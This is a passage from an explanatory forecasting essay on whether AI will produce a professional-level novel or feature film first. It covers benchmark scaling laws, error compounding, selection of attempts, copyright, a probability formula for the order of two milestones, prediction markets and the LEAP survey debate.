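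A team at Apple did much better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted the share of right answers, Q, with this formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the pⁿ calculation above, where −ln Q is n times the loss per token. They used their smaller runs to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6, on a set of school mathematics problems.

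However, they fitted the formula only to results at least five points above chance. It predicts how a score will keep rising once it has started to rise, so it doesn't help much with a task that no model can do yet.

Newer results are similarly mixed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted a combined benchmark score of 0.3837 for a model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.3865. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks and kept eight that rose clearly with compute. It dropped one because it had too few questions, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) because scores fell as compute grew, and WinoGrande (which tests what a pronoun refers to) because scores stayed at chance. Yet Krajewski and colleagues, whose models were much larger, predicted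 WinoGrande scores to within 1.2 points, so a benchmark that shows no progress at one scale can still be predictable at another.

Careless experiments may cause some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no scaling law in small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings per size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. That result is about loss, though, and they say attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results even with well-chosen measures.

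Outsiders rarely have the data to make such predictions for leading models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The benchmarks that researchers can predict also consist mostly of short answers and small programs, which are very different from novels and films.

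### Three hundred scenes without a fault

Length matters for creative works too. Suppose a work has 300 scenes and is sound only if every scene is. If each scene independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole work has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). If the chance per scene rises to 99.9%, the chance for the whole work rises to about 74%. A test of single scenes would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, which is easy to overlook, even though most works would now be sound.

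A work of n scenes has a 50% chance of having no faults when the fault rate per scene is about 0.69/n, which is 0.23% for 300 scenes and 0.077% for 900. If the fault rate halved every year, the 900-scene work would reach a 50% chance about 1.6 years after the 300-scene one. The order of two milestones can therefore depend on how many parts each work has, even if the model handles the parts equally well.

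Real faults aren't independent, which can make long works easier to produce than these figures suggest. If a model misreads the plan in one novel out of ten and fills that novel with contradictions, the other nine may be fine. A program that finds and repairs faults also makes a sound long work more likely.

### What selection changes

People avoid the compounding problem by discarding failed attempts. The *Hell Grind* team needed about 64 attempts for each finished shot. If one attempt in 64 is usable, the chance of getting at least one usable shot in 64 attempts is 1 − (63/64)⁶⁴, or about 63%. An editor who allows up to 640 attempts per shot has a 99% chance of finding usable versions of every shot in a 300-shot film. Since the editor can stop at the first usable attempt for each shot, the film takes about 19,200 attempts on average.

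A program that always accepted the first attempt would succeed with probability (1/64)³⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁵⁴². The same video model can therefore be good enough for level B but far too unreliable for level C, so level B can arrive much earlier.

Level C allows selection if a program does it, but the program has to be extremely accurate. Suppose it accepts every usable shot and wrongly accepts 1% of the unusable ones. It would then accept 0.63 unusable shots for every usable one, so 39% of the shots in the film would be bad. To get that down to 1%, it could accept only about one in 6,200 unusable shots. If the video model improved until one attempt in four was usable, the program could accept one in 300 and still meet the 1% target. A better video model lowers the accuracy the program needs, so level C could arrive quite abruptly if both improve together.

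Programs already make this kind of selection in coding, where tests identify a working solution. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming problems helped more when the model had been trained with more compute. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the value of parallel attempts depends strongly on the task, so results from coding may not carry over to films. That is even less likely for novels, where a scene that reads well may contradict another 200 pages away.

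### Gradual progress and the quality bar

The broadest evidence on real work suggests that longer tasks are only slightly harder. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI answers to over 6,000 kinds of workplace task. The evaluators had experience in the relevant occupation and weren't told that the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use it without edits.

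On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take from five minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

When a task was ten times as long, the success rate fell only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53.4%. If the longer task had consisted of ten independent steps, each as hard as the shorter task, the rate would have fallen to 0.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the decline with length is about four times as steep in METR's software tasks. They describe progress in their own data as a rising tide, with gradual improvement on all tasks, rather than crashing waves, with sudden improvement on one group of tasks at a time.

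But the models were told to write at most 700 words, so even a task that takes a person several days produced only a page or two. The study therefore can't show that errors compound slowly over a whole novel. It also covers only text, and its tasks come with all the information needed to do them.

When progress is gradual, the order in which milestones arrive depends more on how strict the standard is. If success rates rise about 8 percentage points a year, a stricter standard that lowers them by 8 points delays arrival by a year. Suppose a milestone requires a 70% success rate, and models would reach it for novels in January 2028 and for films in July 2028. If judges then demand better endings from novels, and this lowers the success rate by 8 points, novels arrive in January 2029 and films come first. If success at novels had instead jumped from 10% to 90% within six months, the same 8-point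 drop would have delayed novels by about 18 days and left the order unchanged.

In the MIT ratings, a small change in the standard for success is enough to shift the success rate by 8 points. Across all the models, 60.0% of answers were good enough to use, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27.0% were better than that. If success rates rise 8 points a year, models reach a given rate about 1.3 years later under the middle standard than under the lowest, and about four years later under the highest. These delays are rough because, in the study's own model, the success rate rises fastest near 50% and more slowly as it approaches 100%.

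### New methods

A trend reflects the methods in use when it was measured, so it can miss the effect of a new one. For images, the decisive new method was diffusion. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, but it had little influence until a team at Berkeley used it to make sharp pictures in June 2020. In May 2021, two OpenAI researchers reported that diffusion models outperformed generative adversarial networks, the leading method until then. Stable Diffusion, which ran on an ordinary gaming computer, was released in August 2022.

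Henighan and colleagues' image scaling laws of October 2020, which described models that didn't use diffusion, implied that near-perfect prediction of even a 32×32 image would take an absurd amount of compute. Less than two years later, Stable Diffusion was making convincing pictures with 256 times as many pixels. The laws were a poor guide to when image generation would arrive, but they weren't necessarily wrong, since a convincing picture doesn't require near-perfect prediction.

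In mathematics, the change came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek published the training method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

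New methods affect some tasks more than others, as scores at a fixed amount of training compute show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate the best score that developers could realistically achieve on six benchmarks with a given amount of compute. On four benchmarks, estimates from older models also fitted newer ones, but on difficult mathematics the achievable score kept rising. The clearest shift came in the summer of 2024, mostly before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. This kind of analysis detects a new method only after models that use it have beaten the old estimate.

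Some researchers foresaw parts of these changes. Sohl-Dickstein's team had the basic method seven years before Stable Diffusion. In 2021 an OpenAI team generated many solutions to each of a set of school math problems and trained a second model to choose among them, which helped about as much as making the first model 30 times as large. But knowing that a method works is not enough to predict which milestones it will bring forward, and researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast the Putnam competition milestone for 2051.

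The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano came closer with forecasts they compared around the start of 2022. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8%. Google DeepMind's model reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't refute a 16% forecast, but neither man had thought the result likely.

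Another new method could change whether books or films come first. A reliable way to grade whole novels automatically would allow the kind of training that worked so well for mathematics. A video model that could keep track of earlier scenes without much computation would remove one of the main obstacles to generating a film. We can't tell from current trends which of these advances will come first.

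### Sora and the price of video

A company may drop a capability that is still improving. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Sora, both the app it had launched six months earlier and the service for developers. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that users' videos cost the company $15 million a day. That would be about $5.5 billion a year, more than 40% of the $13.1 billion in 2025 revenue reported in City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*. The estimate comes from outside the company, but OpenAI itself gave limited computing capacity as a reason for the closure.

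OpenAI wanted that capacity for more profitable work. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff to concentrate on productivity, especially for business customers. Anthropic was strong in that market, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. The closure also ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters, though no money had changed hands. Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

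The closure probably had little effect on when AI video as a whole reaches the next level. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 four months later, and Google continued to improve its own models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI intends to bring Sora back. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI could have mistaken a decision about costs for a technical limit.

The money going into coding may help books more than films. The same language models write programs and prose, and training them to manage a large program may also teach them to keep track of a long plot. Video models need a separate budget, though Level C films would still benefit somewhat because they also depend on language models.

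Video companies may also have little reason to aim for whole films. In *There is no God Tier video model*, Moore (2025) described models that specialise in anime, talking characters, or cheap and fast clips, and expected much of the coming progress to be in products built around them. Moore works for a venture capital firm and was inviting founders of such products to contact her, so she had an interest in that prediction. But if advertisers pay well for 15-second clips, a company can make a lot of money without trying to generate a feature film.

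### Copyright

Copyright law affects which works developers can train on and what their systems may produce. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of lawfully bought books for training was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, training on books will be cheap, since 200,000 books at $20 each would cost $4 million, plus scanning.

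Film companies have challenged the systems' output as well as their training. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same in September. When Sora users began making videos of famous characters that autumn, the Motion Picture Association complained of infringement. OpenAI then allowed protected characters only if their owners opted in, according to Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*. Disney agreed to its licence about two months later.

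A few studios own a large share of the best-known films, so a handful of lawsuits or licences could block or open up much of the best training material for video, whereas book rights are spread over many thousands of authors and publishers. Buying copies for training is less useful with films than with books, because US law generally forbids breaking the copy protection on a disc, even for someone who owns it. Legal obstacles are therefore more likely to delay films than books, unless the studios license their archives or build the systems themselves.

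## How can one put a probability on an order?

A forecaster who can't tell whether novels or films will reach level D first can still estimate how likely each order is. The calculation needs a date range for each milestone and an estimate of how strongly the two dates are correlated. Choosing these inputs is the hard part, and the defensible choices below give a 35% to 74% chance that the novel comes first.

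### The procedure

1. Fix both milestones at the same level, with the same kind of date (feasible, demonstrated or accepted) and the same limit on cost. Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* has useful wording for a work from one request. The prompt can be up to 2,048 characters long, and focus groups may choose between finished films, but nobody may select or join individual shots.
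2. Name the judges and the pass mark, so that nobody can tighten the standard for whichever work arrives first.
3. List what AI still lacks for each milestone, and mark the items that appear on both lists.
4. Estimate a median date for each, along with the quartiles, the dates by which the milestone has a 25% and a 75% chance of having arrived.
5. Estimate how closely the dates move together. Suppose you learned that the film would arrive three years later than you expected. If you would then move your forecast for the novel by a year and a half, and your two date ranges are equally wide, the correlation is 0.5.
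6. Calculate the chance of each order, then repeat the calculation with other inputs that a reasonable person might choose.

People tend to make the ranges in step 4 too narrow because they consider only their own doubts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of 339 experts. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the total variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Someone with no reason to trust one expert over another would therefore need a standard deviation about 1.4 times a typical expert's.

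### The formula

If the two dates follow normal distributions (bell curves), the chance that A comes before B is:

P(A before B) = Φ((mB − mA) / √(sA² + sB² − 2r·sA·sB))

- mA and mB are the median dates, in years from now.
- sA and sB are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the possible dates are. A date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of its median.
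- r is the correlation between the dates. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if they are independent.
- Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

The top of the fraction is A's expected lead, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates.

Suppose A's median is 3 years away, B's is 5, and both have a standard deviation of 3 years. If the dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √(9 + 9) = 4.24 years. Dividing the two-year lead by 4.24 gives 0.47, and Φ(0.47) is 68%, the chance that A comes first. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap falls to √(18 − 14.4) = 1.90 years, the ratio rises to 1.05, and A's chance of coming first rises to 85%.

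### Why shared causes matter less for the order

A shortage of computing chips might delay both milestones by four years. The median dates would move from 3 and 5 years away to 7 and 9, but A's would still be two years earlier.

The same thing happens inside the formula. In the example, each date has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 9. With a correlation of 0.8, shared causes account for 7.2 of this and separate causes for 1.8. Subtracting one date from the other cancels the shared part and leaves 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 under the square root. If shared causes accounted for all of the variance, A would be certain to come first, even though each date would still be uncertain by several years.

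Shared causes cancel completely only if they move both dates by the same amount. Suppose the price of computing is the only source of uncertainty, but the film needs so much more computing that the standard deviation of its date is 4.5 years, compared with 1.5 years for the novel. With the same two-year lead, the novel has only a 75% chance of coming first, despite a correlation of 1. Some causes lower the correlation by moving the dates in opposite directions. For example, a company that moves its computing from video to language models delays films and may speed up novels.

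Correlation can only strengthen an existing lead. If the medians are equal, the chance is 50% for any correlation below 1.

### Skewed dates and milestones that never arrive

In the example, the normal distribution gives A a 16% chance of having arrived already, although A is still in the future. The distribution is also symmetrical, whereas forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates.

Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), a question about the newspaper's best-seller list, shows this skew. In July 2025 the median forecast was March 2029, and the quartiles were November 2026 and March 2034. The later quartile was five years from the median, and the earlier one was 2.3 years from it. The forecast looks much more symmetrical if the waits from July 2025 are compared as ratios. The median wait was about 2.7 times the wait to the earlier quartile,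 and the wait to the later quartile was about 2.4 times the median wait.

Using the natural logarithms of the waiting times in the formula fixes this. Each m becomes the logarithm of the median wait, and each s becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the longer quartile and the median, divided by 0.674. If the longer quartile is twice the median, s is 1.03. In this version, dates in the past are impossible, and a shared slowdown multiplies both waits by the same factor instead of adding the same number of years to each.

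Neither version allows for a milestone that never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how to ask about that possibility separately. Experts estimated the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then the date if that happened. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would see a 40% chance of that happening by 2050, since 40% is half of 80%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which the experts' median forecasts put between 2050 and 2065.

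The same separation works for an order:

P(A first) = P(both arrive) × P(A before B, if both arrive) + P(only A arrives)

### A level D film and a level D novel

For video generation and book writing, the demonstrated date is the most practical one to use because outsiders can check it. Each work must come from a request of a few sentences and take at most $100,000 of computing to produce.

For the novel, seven publishers' editors could read three generated novels mixed with three published first novels, without knowing which are which. AI would meet the milestone if at least four editors rated the same generated novel as professional. Seven critics could do the same with films, using low-budget cinema releases for comparison. The film test is harder to keep blind because critics may recognise generated footage at a glance.

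The third step is to list what is missing. The post *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* gives an unusually detailed list for films. In July 2026 its author tried to have language models adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in charge of eleven other models. The resulting film runs almost 108 minutes, and the author considers it a failure even with human help.

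Claude could manage hours of video generation and fix software faults without supervision. But its first storyboard ran only 49 minutes, and it repeatedly put too much action into eight-second shots. The video models confused left and right and gave lines to the wrong characters. The author watched each cut and typically wrote about 400 lines of corrections, but the language models fixed the main kinds of problem and forgot the rest.

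The production used 849 of its 6,358 clips, about one in seven, while the *Hell Grind* team used one in 64. The higher rate is probably due more to weaker checking than to better footage, especially since shots that failed once were likely to fail again. At $0.10 a second, all the footage would have cost about $5,100, well under the limit.

The author expects all these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027. Fixing them might produce a film people can follow, but critics would also have to rate it as professional, and this attempt took its story from a published novel. A level D novel needs no footage, but AI still can't reliably choose between drafts and keep a plot consistent to the last chapter. Both works need a long story that professionals respect, so their arrival dates should be fairly strongly correlated.

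The table shows three sets of illustrative inputs. Waits are in years from December 2026, and the longer quartile is always twice the median.

| Main assumption | Median wait for novel | Median wait for film | Correlation | Chance that the novel comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage is a large extra obstacle | 3 | 5 | 0.7 | 74% |
| Story is the main obstacle for both | 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 69% |
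| Editors are stricter than critics | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 35% |

In the first row, the top of the fraction is ln 5 − ln 3 = 0.51. The bottom is √(2 × 1.03² × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.80. The result is 0.64, and Φ(0.64) is 74%.

If the story is the main obstacle, the novel leads by one year instead of two, but its chance of coming first is almost as high because the two dates are strongly correlated. The last row assumes that good pictures and music can make up for an ordinary script, while editors reject any novel that weakens in the middle. This is possible, but the reader tests and film reviews described earlier fit the first two rows better.

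A forecaster who can't choose between the rows should average the final probabilities, weighted by how plausible each row seems. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give the novel a 65% chance of coming first.

One or both milestones may never arrive. Suppose the chance is 85% that both arrive, 8% that only the novel does, 2% that only the film does and 5% that neither does. If both arrive, the first row gives the novel a 74% chance of coming first. The novel's overall chance of coming first is then 0.85 × 74% + 8%, or 71%, and the film's is 24%.

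### Public forecasts about films and bestsellers

Public forecasts offer a check on these dates, but the available questions set different standards for films and books. The film questions are mostly about what AI can do, while the book questions are about sales and authorship.

For films, the main forecast is the Manifold question about a studio-quality film from one prompt, which also has a version with a lower quality bar. Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box*… requires commercial success, and AI must create at least 99% of the script, dialogue and other core creative content.

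For books, Metaculus has the best-seller question above and *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020), which sets a deadline of 2030. Terminator2's question, *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book by*…, requires the cover or title page to credit an AI as the author or main co-author. A human editor may help, but an AI-written book published under a person's name doesn't count.

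| Question | What has to happen | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, high-quality film | AI can make a studio-quality film from one prompt by early 2028 | 26% | April 2026 |
| Manifold, low-quality film | AI can make a film as good as *The Room* from one prompt in 2028 | 68% | September 2024 |
| Manifold, box office | an AI-generated film becomes a major success | February 2037 | February 2026 |
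| Metaculus, first bestseller | an AI-generated book reaches the New York Times list | October 2029 | August 2025 |
| Metaculus, 2030 deadline | a book by a language model reaches the list before 2030 | 60% | October 2025 |
| Terminator2 | a book that credits an AI as author reaches the list by the end of 2028 | 34% | April 2026 |

The box-office question had only four traders and Terminator2's question had only two, so neither forecast deserves much weight. The question about a high-quality film had about 4,400 traders.

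On one Manifold market, the chance of a high-quality film was 40% in February 2025 and 38% that May. It later fell to 26%, even though video models improved. Traders discussed OpenAI's closure of Sora as a bad sign, but forecasts with a fixed deadline also tend to fall as time runs out.

A 60% chance for a bestseller and a 26% chance for a film don't show that books are ahead, because the book has two more years and could get there through publicity, while the film has to match a big studio's work. A generated novel could also become a bestseller without anyone being able to settle the question, since none of the AI-heavy novels in the Amazon study described earlier was labelled as such. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the*… had the opposite problem, because it required a serious claim of AI authorship rather than proof. Traders gave it a 43% chance at one point,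 but no such book had appeared on the list by the end of 2025.

Two Metaculus questions make a fairer comparison, because both use an accepted date. The median forecast was October 2029 for the bestseller and June 2029 for a generated film topping a streaming chart. That four-month gap is small compared with the forecasts' ranges, which span many years, so the probability that the film comes first is near 50%. The film also has to reach first place, while the book only has to appear on its list.

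### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

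Two of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and to write Oscar-calibre screenplays, each "with little or no human involvement". Neither requires video, so the bet compares books with scripts, not with films. It also may not settle whether books or scripts came first, because Brundage could win even if AI failed at both.

The bet's rules are a good model for a question about feasibility. A panel of judges will decide whether AI could do each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, for example because there is no commercial demand.

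The odds are harder to interpret. In an ordinary bet with these stakes, Brundage would have to be more than 91% sure of winning to expect a profit (20,000/22,000). But both men have promised to donate their own stakes, win or lose, so the result only decides who chooses the charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters answering a Metaculus question on who would win gave Brundage a 17% chance. That forecast covers all ten tasks in the bet, so it doesn't give the probability of prize-worthy books alone.

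### The LEAP panel's 23%

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues asked about novels and films together. They described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In each, AI has to do the listed tasks reliably and cost no more than a human professional.

| Scenario | Novels | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | AI writes respectable short stories, but novels need heavy human rewriting | – |
| Moderate progress | AI drafts 100,000-word novels that mainstream publishers could release after normal editing | – |
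| Rapid progress | AI writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize | The same AI turns it into an engaging two-hour film |

These scenarios assume that a publishable novel comes before a film. The experts could not disagree with that order, because none of the scenarios combines a good generated film with poor generated novels.

The LEAP survey asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The first release of the LEAP report gave this predicted share of votes as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, which the survey hadn't asked for.

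Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*…, and titotal worked through the difference between a probability and an expected vote share in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to vote correctly would also answer 23%.

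An expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible vote shares. If they had used absolute error, the first expert's best answer would have been 17%, the more likely of her two outcomes.

titotal suspects that many respondents simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one of them, the forecaster David Mathers, said he had. If so, the average mixes answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report's wording but defended asking about votes, because a vote share can be checked in 2030, while people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Its researchers also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question.

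Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and there is no option for less progress. In the discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*…, one of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with slower progress.

Even a correctly measured probability of the rapid-progress scenario wouldn't be a forecast for novels. The scenario also includes new cancer treatments and robots that fix plumbing, so a panelist could choose it as the best match even if no generated novel deserved a prize.

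### Scoring the forecast

We know the order as soon as one milestone arrives. If a level D novel appears in 2029 and no film has reached level D by then, the novel came first. But the judges should promptly test the best available film, because it may have reached level D months earlier without anyone checking. The forecaster should state in advance what counts as a tie, such as two demonstrations in the same month.

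The Brier score then works as it does for any other event. Someone who gave the novel a 74% chance of coming first scores 0.07 (0.26²) if the novel comes first and 0.55 (0.74²) if the film does. One result can't separate skill from luck, so a forecaster needs to be scored on many pairs, preferably with few milestones in common. Honest forecasts give the best expected score under this rule, but Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to exaggerate.

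If neither milestone has arrived, nobody can score the order yet, and counting it as a half-success would be arbitrary. A forecaster can avoid a long wait by setting a deadline and giving probabilities for three outcomes. Using the inputs in the first row of the table for films and novels, the forecast for the end of 2029 is:

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Probability | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
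| The novel has come first | 42% | 0.56 |
| The film has come first | 13% | 1.14 |
| Neither has arrived | 45% | 0.50 |

The score is the sum of the squared errors for all three outcomes. A lower score is still better, and giving each outcome a probability of one third always scores 0.67.

If neither has arrived by the deadline, both date forecasts should move later, but the order forecast barely changes. With the same inputs, the chance that the novel comes first falls from 74% to 71%.
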